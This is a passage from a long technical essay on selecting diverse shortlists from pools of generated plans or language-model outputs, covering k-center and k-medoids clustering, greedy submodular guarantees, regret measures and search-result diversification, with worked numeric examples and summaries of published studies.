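These figures assume that people see only the exemplars. As with Tao's lists, a second look makes a large difference. If people can also see everything in the group of the exemplar they like best, the share who never see their favourite falls from 32% to under 2% with A, B and E as exemplars of the three groups, and from 80% to 19% with A, G and H. A clustered shortlist loses most of its benefit if people can't open the groups.

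### Finding the exemplars

Both k-center and k-medoids are NP-hard in general, so programs use approximate methods on large pools. For k-center they use farthest-first. Its guarantee, a covering radius at most twice the best possible, follows from the same kind of counting as the proof for dispersion:

1. Suppose the best list of *k* plans has a covering radius of *r*. Every plan in the pool is then within *r* of some member of that list.
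2. Let *R* be the covering radius of the list that farthest-first builds, and let *p* be a plan at distance *R* from its nearest exemplar.
3. Farthest-first could have added *p* at any step, and *p* was always at least *R* away, so each plan it did add was at least *R* from the earlier ones.
4. The *k* exemplars and *p* are therefore *k* + 1 plans, all at least *R* apart. Two of them must be within *r* of the same member of the best list, so they are at most 2*r* apart, and *R* is at most 2*r*.

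No fast method can guarantee less than twice the best radius unless P = NP. The argument is like the one for dispersion, except that people who know each other are 1 apart and strangers are 2 apart. A list of *k* people then has a radius of 1 only if everyone else knows at least one of them, and deciding whether such a list exists is NP-hard.

In the example, farthest-first does much better than its guarantee. Starting from A gives a radius of 3.16, and starting from H gives the best possible 2.83. With a small pool, a program can try every starting plan and keep the best result.

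For k-medoids, the standard search works by swapping:

1. Start with any *k* plans as exemplars.
2. For every pair of a listed plan and an unlisted one, calculate the total distance if the two changed places.
3. Make the swap that reduces the total most.
4. Repeat until no swap reduces it.

Suppose the search starts from the farthest-first list, A, C and F, which has a total distance of 11.57. Of the 15 possible swaps, the best replaces F with H and lowers the total to 8.89. In the next round, the best swap replaces C with G and lowers the total to 8.48, after which no swap helps. Both swaps replaced a skyline plan with a dominated one, and the maximum regret ratio rose from 6.3% to 20%. On larger pools, the search can also stop too early, at a list that no single swap would improve but changing two plans at once would.

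### Why frequency decides what people see

k-medoids adds up distances over every plan in the pool, so a plan that appears twice counts twice. Suppose the generator had produced F a second time. The list A, G and H would then have a total distance of 11.31, and replacing A with F would lower it to 10.12. The best list would become F and G with either E or H. A would disappear, although it is the favourite of a fifth of people and nothing about it has changed. Someone who cares only about savings would get 8 instead of 10.

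k-means has the same sensitivity. In a pool where ninety outputs share one idea and ten have others, the small differences among the ninety can add up to more than the large differences among the ten. The program may then divide the common idea into several clusters while squeezing the rest into one.

k-center ignores repetition, because a copy of a plan is exactly as close to its exemplar as the original. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, chose it for this kind of reason. They had generated more than 410,000 scenarios in which an AI system has to trade one value against another, such as following instructions against sound business advice. To thin them out, they compared embeddings with a weighted k-center method and chose it over k-means and facility location, a method that adds up closeness to the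 chosen items much as k-medoids does. They wanted to be sure of including outliers, scenarios unlike all the others.

Their weights made the program prefer, among similar scenarios, those on which twelve AI models disagreed most. Strictly speaking, their aim is max-min dispersion, but the distinction matters little in practice because the greedy algorithm they used is guaranteed to come within a factor of two of the best result for both aims. Thinning still left 43,960 scenarios with high disagreement among all twelve models, so the method removed repetition for an automated analysis and did not produce a list for a person to read.

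Whether to favour larger clusters depends on what their size indicates. On easy mathematics problems, as the previous section described, the solutions most similar to the rest of the pool were more often right, so a cluster's size is some evidence that its solutions are correct. When the choice is a matter of taste, a large cluster reflects what the generator tends to produce. Zhang and colleagues observed that their three generating models differed in style and favoured different topics, and they split the work among the three to get more variety.

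### How alike the outputs of language models are

Language models repeat themselves and one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "Write a metaphor about time". They then turned the responses into embeddings and calculated the average similarity between each model's 50 responses to the same request.

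The average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases and 0.9 in about 44%. Responses paired at random from the whole collection had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2. That comparison exaggerates the repetition, because any two metaphors about time share a subject, and Jiang and colleagues caution that it shows only the scale of the measure. The study also didn't measure how similar 50 people's metaphors would be. A sampling method meant to increase variety, run at a high setting, reduced the share of cases above 0.8 to 61%.

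Responses from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own way of answering, all 50 would have come from one model. When asked to describe a slim iPhone case with bold designs, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". On a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 metaphors about time formed two visible groups, a large one around the idea that time is a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Reducing embeddings to two dimensions can merge groups that are separate in the original space, so there may have been more than two ideas.

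Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *G2*, counted distinct answers more directly. They generated ten answers to each prompt in NoveltyBench, a test that sorts a model's answers into groups of equivalent ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.50 distinct answers on average, Llama-3.3-70B gave 1.70 and GPT-4o gave 1.95. Two much smaller models gave more, 4.02 for Llama3-8B and 3.60 for Qwen2.5-7B, but their answers got lower quality ratings. All these models, like those Jiang and colleagues tested, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give more or fewer distinct answers.

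If ten answers contain only two distinct ones, clustering them into five groups still produces only two distinct exemplars. The program has to create more variety when it generates the pool. One approach is to show the model its previous answers and ask for something new. With Llama3-8B, this raised the number of distinct answers from 4.02 to 6.58 but lowered the average quality rating from 7.97 to 4.73.

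Ruan and colleagues' own method, G2, runs three copies of the same model. The first receives only the request, the second receives the earlier answers and is meant to depart from them, and the third is meant to imitate them. Wherever the first copy is uncertain about the next word, G2 favours words that the second rates higher than the third does. This gave 5.80 distinct answers at a quality of 7.79. Asking several models is another option, but the overlap Jiang and colleagues found suggests it helps less than one might hope.

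### From a hundred outputs to a few exemplars

When the pool does contain different ideas, a program usually finds them in four steps:

1. An embedding model computes an embedding for each output.
2. The program goes through the outputs in some order and deletes any that are too similar to one it has already kept.
3. It sorts the remaining outputs into clusters.
4. It picks one exemplar from each cluster.

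After the second step, how often an idea appears matters less, because fifty copies of it become one or two before the clustering starts. This step needs a threshold for "too similar" and an order for checking the plans, and both can change the result. Suppose the program deletes any of the eight plans that is less than 3 points from one it has kept. In alphabetical order it keeps A, B, D and F. In reverse alphabetical order it keeps H, G and A. If it starts with the plan that has the highest weighted sum, using 0.6 for savings and 0.4 for speed, it keeps A, B, E and F, the best list of four by maximum regret ratio. Putting the best outputs first is therefore a sensible default when some measure of quality exists.

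No single similarity threshold suits all requests. A similarity of 0.8 would strongly suggest duplication if responses to a request were normally at 0.3. But on most of the requests in Jiang and colleagues' study, the average similarity between pairs of responses from one model was above 0.8, so a program with that threshold would delete much of the pool, including responses a reader would consider different.

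Some programs link every pair of outputs closer than a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster, which avoids choosing the number of clusters. This can put outputs with little in common in the same cluster, because the first may resemble the second and the second the third without the first resembling the third. With a threshold of 3, the eight plans form the same three groups that k-medoids found. With a threshold of 3.2, C links to D, and every plan except A joins a single cluster. That cluster includes both B and F, although they are 9.43 apart.

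Another common way to choose the number of clusters is to keep adding them until one more no longer reduces the total distance by much. In the example, the smallest total distances for one to five clusters are 28.5, 13.0, 8.5, 5.7 and 3.4. The large drop is from one cluster to two, so this rule gives two clusters. Their medoids are G and H, and nobody with a linear utility prefers either of them.

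The clustering method also depends on the pool's size. Ruan and colleagues needed a few representatives of the answers a model had already given, so that its later answers could avoid them. They argue that ordinary clustering works poorly on a few items with long embeddings, so they used farthest-first traversal instead.

The exemplar from each cluster can be the medoid, the output with the highest probability under the model, or the output that a rating model scores highest. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, recommend setting a minimum probability rather than maximizing it. They found that very improbable answers are usually wrong, but that above a moderate level, a higher probability is not a better sign of a right answer. Probabilities also tend to rise as a text goes on, which favours long answers.

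Ratings from another model may provide little basis for choosing among members of a cluster, which are often about equally good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgements on each of 750 responses and 500 pairs of responses, and compared them with scores from language models, including some trained or instructed to act as judges. The scores matched people's judgements less well when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

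### Grouping by meaning and by behaviour

Embeddings group texts by overall resemblance, which the previous section showed can depend more on wording than on whether an answer is right. A program can instead group outputs that mean the same thing, for example by testing for *mutual entailment*. One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second, and two texts belong together if each entails the other. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "1932 was the year the bridge opened" entail each other. "The bridge opened in the 1930s" follows from either of them but does not entail them, so it stays separate, although its embedding may be very close to theirs.

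*AutoDiscovery* (2025), which describes a system for open-ended scientific discovery, groups research hypotheses in a similar way. A language model answers yes or no to whether two sets of hypotheses describe the same statistical behaviour. The instructions require identical conditions, the same variables even if the names differ, and an equivalent relationship between those variables. For example, a claim that exercise lowers blood pressure in adults over 60 would not merge with the same claim about adults in general.

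With written instructions, a person can read the definition of "the same" and object to it. This definition would merge two hypotheses that predict the same relationship for different biological reasons, which could hide the more interesting reason from a scientist. Comparing outputs in pairs also takes more computation than embedding them. A pool of 100 has 4,950 pairs, so it can help to compare only outputs whose embeddings are fairly close. The model may also give inconsistent answers, such as matching the first output with the second and the second with the third, but not the first with the third.

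For code, a system can ignore the text of the candidates, run them all on the same test inputs, and group those that produce the same outputs. Suppose several programs round numbers to the nearest whole number. Given 1.2 and 3.7, they all return 1 and 4. Given 2.5, some return 3, while others return 2 because they round halves to the nearest even number. Without an input such as 2.5, the programs would all fall into one group and the user wouldn't learn that there was a choice. Grouping by behaviour also ignores anything the outputs don't show, such as speed, readability and the outside libraries a program needs, any of which may be why a developer prefers one candidate.

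### What clustering gained on reasoning problems

Shi and colleagues tested clustering of texts by their embeddings on problems with checkable answers. They had Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, write 100 answers to each problem from GSM8K and from BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks. They compared three ways of reducing the 100 answers to *k*:

- keeping the *k* answers with the highest probability
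- clustering the answers by shared strings of characters and keeping the likeliest answer in each cluster
- clustering embeddings with k-means and keeping the likeliest answer in each cluster

*Coverage* is the share of problems for which at least one of the kept answers is right. Clustering embeddings gave the highest coverage at every list length tested. With three answers kept, its coverage was 3 to 4 percentage points higher than that of keeping the most likely answers, and with 25 it reached up to 95%, compared with 92%. The size of the embedding model hardly mattered. With ten answers kept, coverage was 91.7% for a model with half a billion parameters and 91.8% for one three times as large.

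This result seems to conflict with the test of PoolDPP, where clustering did slightly worse than repeated sampling on GSM8K, but the two comparisons had different baselines. Shi and colleagues compared clustering with picking the likeliest answers in the pool. Those answers tend to resemble one another, so a list of them is easier to beat than ten answers drawn independently. The comparison shows that clustering beats picking by probability, but it did not test whether clustering beats random selection.

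In one case, Shi and colleagues sorted 100 answers to a problem into ten clusters. The problem asks for the largest number of members a marching band could have, given how they fit into two rectangular formations. Of the 100 answers, 22 were right, and nine clusters contained at least one right answer. But only five clusters had a right answer as their most likely one.

Five right answers on a list of ten is a good result, since ten chosen at random would contain 2.2 on average. But in four clusters the exemplar was wrong although another answer in the cluster was right, because answers with similar text were not always equally correct. A reader who judged those clusters by their exemplars would dismiss them. She could still find a right answer in another cluster, but a person choosing among business plans or designs might have only one cluster that suits her, and a poor exemplar would lead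 her to reject it.

Shi and colleagues think this procedure takes too much computation for routine use, because the model has to write many answers that nobody will read. Their method, SemDiD, steers the model towards different regions of the embedding space while it writes. With 25 answers per problem, it improved coverage by 1.4% to 5.2% across their tests.

### Research hypotheses

Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes research hypotheses, uses several agents built on language models to process the candidates before they reach an expert. One agent generates hypotheses by exploring the literature and simulating scientific debates, and another reviews them, partly by searching the web. A ranking agent runs tournaments that compare hypotheses in pairs, using a simulated debate to decide each match. Another agent simplifies hypotheses, extends them or draws on several to write new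 ones. A proximity agent estimates how similar the hypotheses are, so that the system can group related ones and remove duplicates. The scientist receives a research overview that summarizes the top-ranked hypotheses.

*Nature* published a paper about the system in May 2026. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the developers of this system and of a similar one called Robin emphasize that a scientist would always be involved. This protects against acting on a bad hypothesis, because the scientist judges what she receives before anyone runs an experiment. It is less help when the system removes a good hypothesis. If the system merged two hypotheses that differ only in which protein they identify as the cause, and kept the wrong one, she may reject it and never learn that the other existed.

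She would be better protected if each exemplar came with the number of hypotheses in its group and a way to read them. Tournament rankings also need to include the number of hypotheses below the cut and a way to read them, because a hypothesis can fall below the cut even when it is distinct from all the others.

### Rare outputs that look like noise

Clustering is least reliable for a plan that resembles nothing else in the pool. Some programs find dense regions and label everything outside them as noise. Suppose a program counts a plan as part of a dense region if at least two other plans are within 2.5 points of it. B, C and G qualify, as do D, E and H. A and F have no neighbours that close, so the program would label them as noise and show nothing like them. If weights are evenly spread, 45% of people have A or F as their favourite.

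The same thing happens to rare ideas from a language model. Suppose a model produces a certain idea once in every hundred outputs on average, and the program generates a hundred. The idea appears in 63% of such pools, and in 58% of those it appears only once, so a rule that discards anything without a near neighbour would remove it. Generating more outputs makes a second copy more likely, which would prevent the rule from discarding the idea, but it also adds copies of the common ideas, which then take more of the places under k-medoids or k-means.

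People who run such programs have good reason to discard isolated outputs, because many are mistakes. An answer may be unlike the others because the model misread the question or stopped halfway through. The embeddings of a brilliant hypothesis and a garbled one can be equally far from the rest. k-center keeps both, which suited Zhang and colleagues because they were looking for unusual cases and had automated checks for what they found. But a list of five options is of little use to a person if most of them are failures.

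A reasonable compromise is to drop outputs below a minimum quality, then give most of the places to representatives of large clusters and reserve one or two for outputs that are far from all of them. The program can also report how many outputs it set aside as noise and let the person read them. In a pool of a hundred there may be only five or ten, few enough to skim.

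## Maximizing the average benefit across possible wants

A reader usually takes one plan from a shortlist, and the list is then worth as much to her as the best plan on it. A second plan that suits her slightly less well adds nothing. But the program that chose the list doesn't know what she wants, so including a plan that would suit a different reader might help a lot. Supporters of the fifth position therefore want the list that gives the reader the most valuable best plan, averaged across everything she might want.

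That average depends on how common each want is, which Nanongkai and colleagues assume nobody knows. But Zeighami and Wong argue in *Finding Average Regret Ratio Minimizing Set in Database* that a website can estimate it from the histories, ratings and reviews of other users, even for a visitor who hasn't logged in. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a planner with no information should start by treating all weights as equally likely and improve the estimate as it interacts with the user.

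### The expected best score

If *S* is the shortlist and each possible reader has a utility function *u*, the value of the list is

value(*S*) = average over *u* of [ highest *u*(*p*) for *p* in *S* ]

where more common utility functions count for more in the average. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the equivalence of optimal recommendation sets and myopically optimal query sets*, call this the *expected utility of selection*.

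Suppose the eight plans have three equally likely readers, who put weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on savings.

| Plan | Worth at weight 0.9 | Worth at weight 0.6 | Worth at weight 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.1 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 5.80 |
| B | 8.6 | 7.4 | 5.4 | 7.13 |
| C | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.2 | 7.07 |
| D | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 5.93 |
| E | 4.5 | 6.0 | 8.5 | 6.33 |
| F | 1.9 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 5.20 |
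| G | 7.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 6.60 |
| H | 3.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.33 |

Ranking the plans by their averages gives B, C and G again, and the average reader's best score on that list is 7.40. The greedy algorithm instead asks at each step how much a plan would add to the list so far:

1. It starts with B, which has the highest average, 7.13.
2. It adds F, which raises the third reader's best score from 5.4 to 9.1 and the average to 8.37. The next best choice, E, would have raised it to 8.17.
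3. It adds A, which raises the first reader's best score from 8.6 to 9.1 and the average to 8.53.

F is the second plan chosen, even though it has the lowest average benefit of the eight. All three readers now have their favourite plan on the list, so no other list can give a higher average benefit.

*Facility location* is the same problem for a company that opens a few warehouses and wants to maximize the total benefit to its customers, each of whom uses only the warehouse that serves her best. When the texts have no scores, a program can treat every text in the pool as a possible want and use similarity as the benefit. The k-medoids method does this with distances instead of similarities, so anyone who uses it implicitly assumes that readers want each kind of plan as often as the generator produces it.

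### Why greedy selection gets at least 63%

Finding the best list is NP-hard, but the average benefit is submodular, so the greedy algorithm has a guarantee. For a single reader, a new plan adds the amount by which it beats the best plan already on her list, or nothing if it doesn't. Adding other plans to the list first can't make its best plan worse, so the new plan adds no more to the longer list than to the shorter one. In the example, E adds 1.03 to the average when the list is B alone, but nothing once F is there. Because this property holds for each reader, it also holds for the average over readers, even if utilities aren't linear and whatever form the distribution takes. Zheng and colleagues showed with a two-plan counterexample that the worst-off reader's happiness isn't submodular.

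The guarantee needs two more facts, that no plan has negative utility and that adding a plan never lowers the value. The argument compares the greedy list with the best possible list of *k* plans:

1. Call the value of the best list *V*, and the value of the greedy list so far *v*. Adding all *k* plans of the best list to the greedy list would raise its value to at least *V*, a gain of at least *V* − *v*.
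2. Because gains shrink as a list grows, the gains from adding each of these *k* plans separately sum to at least that much. At least one of them therefore adds (*V* − *v*)/*k* or more.
3. The greedy algorithm adds the plan with the largest gain, so each step closes at least 1/*k* of the remaining gap.
4. After *k* steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of *V*.

The list therefore has at least 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)^*k* of the best possible value, which is 75% for two plans, 70% for three and 65% for ten. As *k* grows, this falls towards 1 − 1/*e*, or 63%, where *e* is about 2.718. Viappiani and Boutilier take the theorem from Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher.

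The greedy algorithm misses the best pair in one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples. Four laptops have scores for battery life and processor speed of (0.05, 1), (0.5, 0.6), (0.6, 0.5) and (1, 0.05). Half of the buyers care only about speed, and half care only about battery life. With the two extreme laptops, every buyer has an option that scores 1 on the feature they care about. Greedy starts with one of the moderate laptops, because they have the highest average score, and ends with a pair whose average benefit is 0.8. The two laptops with the highest average scores have an average benefit of only 0.6 as a pair.

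For a list of plans, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. In the eight-plan example, it ensures that a three-plan list is worth about 6.0, but B alone is worth 7.13. If every score were 100 points higher, almost any list would exceed 63% of the best value. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many readers lose their favourites. The better reasons to use the greedy algorithm are that its lists are often much better than the guaranteed minimum and that its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the pool.

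### Average regret and the chance of a hit

Zeighami and Wong minimize the *average regret ratio*, the expected share of utility that a reader loses by seeing only the list. Dividing by each reader's best possible utility keeps people who give high scores to everything from dominating the average. The problem is otherwise the same, because average regret is 1 minus the average share that readers keep, and that average share is submodular.

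They distinguish their aim from the *k-hit query*, which picks the list most likely to contain the reader's favourite. They object that this query ignores how badly the list serves readers whose favourite it leaves out, and they illustrate the difference with an example of four guests and four hotels.

| Hotel | Worth to Alex | Worth to Jerry | Worth to Tom | Worth to Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday Inn | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
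| Shangri-La | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Intercontinental | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Hilton | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 |

Each hotel is one guest's favourite, so any list of two omits the favourites of half the guests. A k-hit query therefore ranks all pairs equally. But the average regret ratio is 8% for the Shangri-La and the Hilton and 30% for the Holiday Inn and the Shangri-La. With the first pair, Alex's utility is 0.7 instead of 0.9 and Sam's is 0.9 instead of 1.

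Zeighami and Wong also compared three rules in a survey. They used each rule to choose five players from 664 basketball players with 22 statistics each, treating all linear weightings as equally likely. They then paid people five cents each to say which set "collectively contains better players". Of 890 participants, 702 passed a check by recognising a picture of Stephen Curry. The set with the lowest average regret got 56% of the votes, the k-hit set 27% and the set built to limit the worst loss 17%.

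The 56% and 27% sets shared four of their five players, so one substitution accounts for the whole gap. Zeighami and Wong suggest that the winning set's fifth player, DeAndre Jordan, complemented the other four, while the 27% set's fifth player, Draymond Green, played for the same team as two of them. The worst-case set included lesser-known players such as Ramon Sessions, so fame may have helped the winning set. The survey asked people about whole sets and not whether their own favourite was included, so it did not test the rules on the players they leave out.

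In a test closer to real tastes, they estimated a distribution of preferences from user ratings of 8,933 songs and compared lists chosen by different rules. The lists chosen to minimize average regret and the k-hit lists both had low average regret. The lists chosen by the worst-case method had higher average regret and a wider spread of losses, and users at every point in the distribution lost more. So on these data, the average-case rule did not lower average regret by making the worst-off users lose more.

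Their algorithm, *Greedy-Shrink*, starts with the whole pool and repeatedly removes the plan whose removal raises average regret the least. With the three readers above, it can delete C, D, E, G and H without raising average regret, which leaves A, B and F. On small datasets, it found the best list every time. Its theoretical guarantee is much weaker. The approximation factor is (*e*^*t* − 1)/*t*, where *t* grows without limit as the plans become better substitutes for one another and is infinite if the pool contains even one plan that is nobody's favourite. Even with a pool of only A, B and F, the formula allows a regret more than 200 trillion times the best possible, so the evidence that Greedy-Shrink works comes from the experiments.

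The program estimates the average over infinitely many utility functions from a random sample of them. Zeighami and Wong show that the estimate is within ε of the true average with confidence 1 − σ if the sample contains at least 3 ln(1/σ)/ε² functions. Their default sample of 10,000 functions gives an error of at most 2.6 percentage points with 90% confidence. Sampling works with any kind of utility function and doesn't become harder as the number of criteria grows.

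### Sets of plans under partly known preferences

Nguyen and colleagues apply the same idea to automated planning, where the program has to create the pool as well as choose from it. Their user cares about a plan's time and cost but can't say exactly how much each matters. A plan's value is *w* × time + (1 − *w*) × cost, with lower values better, and the planner has a probability distribution for *w*. They score a set of plans by the expected value of the plan in it that is best for the user's *w*. This measure, *Integrated Convex Preference* (ICP), comes from research on scheduling.

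Drawing values of *w* at random and finding the best plan for each can produce a poor set. In an example with seven plans from Nguyen and colleagues, the plan with a time of 12 and a cost of 5 is best for every *w* up to 0.67, so several draws can return the same plan. Searching for one weight at a time also ignores what the set already contains. Suppose it contains plans with times and costs of (6, 22) and (10, 12), and the next draw is *w* = 0.8. The plan (4, 25) then scores 8.2 and (12, 5) scores 10.6, where lower is better, so the search picks (4, 25). But adding (4, 25) gives the set an expected value of about 10.1, while adding (12, 5) gives about 7.7.

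A *sequential* method avoids this by searching at each step for the plan that most improves the set's ICP, but a poor first plan can misdirect the search. Their *hybrid* method finds three plans by sampling, then adds others sequentially. They tested it on 60 problems from planning competitions, with up to ten plans per set and ten minutes per problem.

When all weights were equally likely, the hybrid sets had better ICP values than sets built for diversity, ignoring the user's preferences, on 57 of the 60 problems. The hybrid method beat sampling on 37. It lost on many of the larger problems because finding the first three plans took most of the ten minutes allowed. The new methods optimize ICP, so this comparison doesn't show that people preferred the resulting sets. It does show that choosing plans for diversity alone misses much of the expected value.

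Nguyen and colleagues also claim that a set with a better ICP value is more likely to be the better set for a randomly drawn user. This doesn't follow, because an average can improve when one person gains a lot and most people lose a little. For the three readers of the eight plans, C and F have an average best score of 8.03, compared with 7.30 for A and B, yet two of the three readers are better off with A and B.

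### The best list is also the best question

When a person picks from a list, she reveals something about what she wants. Viappiani and Boutilier proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (2010) that, under very general assumptions, the list that serves her best now is also the one from which the program learns the most about her preferences.

Suppose the program shows B and C to one of the three readers and asks which she prefers. If she picks C, she must be the reader with weight 0.1, and the program can recommend F, which is worth 9.1 to her. If she picks B, she is one of the other two, and B is the best recommendation for them on average. The expected score is 8.37 if the program makes a recommendation after her answer, compared with 7.40 if she simply chooses between B and C.

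Replacing each option with the plan that the program would recommend after that answer turns B and C into B and F. A reader of the new list can always pick the plan that the program would have recommended to her, so the list is worth at least as much as the question was. The same replacement works for any question, so the best list is worth at least as much as any question of the same size. The best list is also worth at least as much when used as a question, because the program can recommend whatever she picks. No other question of that size can therefore be better.

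The result applies only to planning one question ahead, and it assumes that people pick the option they like best. If they make mistakes, the best list and the best question can differ. Viappiani and Boutilier model people who confuse two options more often the closer the options are in value. In one of their examples, where answers are very noisy, one pair is the best list and a different pair is the best question. With two options, however, the average loss from such mistakes is at most a difference in value so small that the person would pick the wrong option 43% of the time.

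*Algorithmic recourse* is advice on what a person can change to reverse an automated decision, such as a refused loan. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) describes a system that offers the person several sets of changes to choose from. The system builds each choice set greedily to maximize expected utility of selection, and it learns from the person's choices.

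### Search results and the meanings of a query

Search engines face a simpler version of the problem, because a query often has a few distinct meanings. In 1998, Carbonell and Goldstein proposed *maximal marginal relevance* (MMR), which builds a list by repeatedly adding the page with the highest

λ × (relevance to the query) − (1 − λ) × (similarity to the most similar page already listed)

Suppose 70% of people who search for "eclipse" mean the event in the sky and 30% mean the software, and a page's relevance is the share of people who mean its subject. If two pages have a similarity of 0.9 when they share a subject and 0.1 when they don't, MMR puts a software page second when λ is below two thirds and an astronomy page second when λ is above it. This λ has the same drawback as the one in Gollapudi and Sharma's formula, which is that it doesn't correspond to anything about the people searching.

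Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, instead maximized the probability that a searcher finds at least one satisfactory page:

Σ over meanings *c* of P(*c*) × [ 1 − Π over pages *d* in *S* of (1 − V(*d*, *c*)) ]

P(*c*) is the probability that the searcher has meaning *c* in mind, and V(*d*, *c*) is the probability that page *d* satisfies a searcher with that meaning in mind. The product is the probability that no page on the list satisfies that searcher. This objective is also submodular, so the greedy algorithm has the same guarantee.

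If every page has an even chance of satisfying someone who wants its subject, the greedy algorithm first adds an astronomy page, for a gain of 0.35. It then adds a second astronomy page, which gains 0.175 because half of the people who wanted astronomy already have what they need, while a software page would gain 0.15. A third astronomy page would gain only 0.0875, so the last place goes to software. If one page satisfied 90% of those who wanted its subject, software would already get the second place. The search engine can check the estimates that determine this balance against what people click.

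*Behaviour Planning* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to plans by counting the behaviours in a set. In its example, the user of a Mars-rover planner cares about the order in which the rovers collect samples and how many rovers take part, and each combination of the two is a *behaviour*. One set of three plans contains two behaviours and another contains three. Max-sum dispersion, when it compares the plans' actions, scores the first set higher, at 0.81 against 0.55, while counting behaviours ranks the second set higher, which is correct for this user. Counting behaviours amounts to assuming that she is equally likely to want each behaviour and that any plan with the one she wants will satisfy her.

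One way to evaluate a list is to score it separately for each meaning of the query, then average the scores, weighted by how common each meaning is. If the score is the share of listed pages on the right subject, three astronomy pages get 0.70, while two astronomy pages and one software page get 0.57. This average still rewards repetition, because a third astronomy page earns credit even for people whom the first one satisfied. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) addressed this with α-nDCG, a measure that reduces a page's credit for a subject by a fixed proportion for each earlier page that covered it.

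### Why accuracy seems to conflict with variety

Designers of recommender systems often describe a trade-off between variety and accuracy. Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) measured it in *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*. They made lists of recommended books more varied by giving weight to how much each book's topics differed from those of the books above it. Average accuracy fell in an offline analysis of 361,349 ratings, but when more than 2,100 people rated their lists, they were more satisfied with the more varied ones. The gain was clearest for lists from an algorithm that recommends books similar to ones the person already likes.

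Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconciling the Accuracy-Diversity Trade-off in Recommendations* that people typically consume only a few of the items a system recommends, but standard accuracy measures add up the quality of every item. In their model, an objective that accounts for this limit produces varied lists without a separate term for variety, while one that ignores it produces uniform lists.

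Viappiani and Boutilier show that the top *k* items would be the best list for a reader who picks from the list at random. For such a reader, a list is worth the average of its items, so B, C and G are worth 6.93 and B, F and A only 6.04. A reader who picks the plan she likes best gets 7.40 from the first list and 8.53 from the second. Random picking is a poor assumption because the purpose of a shortlist is to let someone choose.

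The argument for variety is weaker when people use many of the items. Someone who listens to a whole playlist benefits from each song she likes, so if she mostly likes jazz, a list with one song from each genre serves her badly. The argument is strongest when a person chooses only one plan, as long as she can tell which plan is best for her.

### The dispute with the worst-case school

Zeighami and Wong have two objections to minimizing the maximum regret ratio. It gives a want that almost nobody has the same influence as a common one, and it rates lists with the same worst loss as equal even if they serve most people very differently. The table compares five lists from the eight-plan example when all weights on savings between 0 and 1 are equally likely.

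| Shortlist | Average loss in points | Maximum regret ratio | People whose favourite is omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, F | 0.06 | 7.6% | 25% |
| A, C, F | 0.10 | 6.3% | 48% |
| A, B, E | 0.13 | 10% | 32% |
| A, C, E | 0.19 | 10% | 55% |
| B, C, E | 0.23 | 10% | 45% |

The last three lists have the same worst loss, yet people lose almost twice as much on average with B, C and E as with A, B and E. The worst-case rule ranks A, C and F above A, B and F because A, B and F has its worst loss for people whose weight on savings is close to 5/13. If the only readers are the three with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, nobody has a weight near 5/13, so leaving out B, the favourite of a third of the readers, benefits no one.

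Supporters of the worst-case approach can object that the average-case rule abandons minorities. Suppose the list has only two places, and that readers with weights 0.9 and 0.6 make up 95% of the population while readers with weight 0.1 make up the other 5%. The list with the best average is then A and B. Including A gives readers with weight 0.9 half a point more than B would, but the minority gets 5.4 instead of 9.1, a loss of 41%. F makes the list only when the minority exceeds about 6% of readers.

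This happens even though the distribution is correct. If the 5% figure is wrong and a third of readers have the weight 0.1, the list is worth 7.30 on average, whereas B and F would be worth 8.37. Such errors can persist because a website that estimates its distribution from past choices gets little information about people who never saw a plan they wanted and left without choosing.

In this example, if the worst-case rule protects a person who doesn't exist, the reader who misses B gets C instead and loses only 0.2 points, whereas each member of a minority wrongly dismissed by the average-case rule loses 3.7. This difference favours some protection against the worst loss when there are few places and the distribution is a guess. One way to combine the aims is to choose the list with the best average among those that keep the maximum regret ratio within a limit, such as 8%. In the table, that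 list is A, B and F, which also omits the fewest favourites. The limit makes little difference when there is enough data to trust the distribution and a place for every sizeable group.

Another compromise is to write down several plausible distributions, score each list by its lowest average benefit under any of them, and choose the list with the highest score. This protects against a wrong estimate, but the lowest of several averages, like the happiness of the worst-off reader, need not be submodular. The 63% guarantee for the simple greedy algorithm then no longer holds, so checking every list is better when the pool is small.

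## Keeping the right option with a stated probability

The rules described so far choose a list for some other merit, such as variety or average benefit, and don't limit the share of people whose favourite is left out. In the eight-plan example, that share ranged from 7% to 80% for lists of three or four. Supporters of the sixth position argue that if a program has to remove options, its designer should decide in advance how often it may remove the right one, and should measure the rate on cases with known answers. This limit then determines the length of the list.

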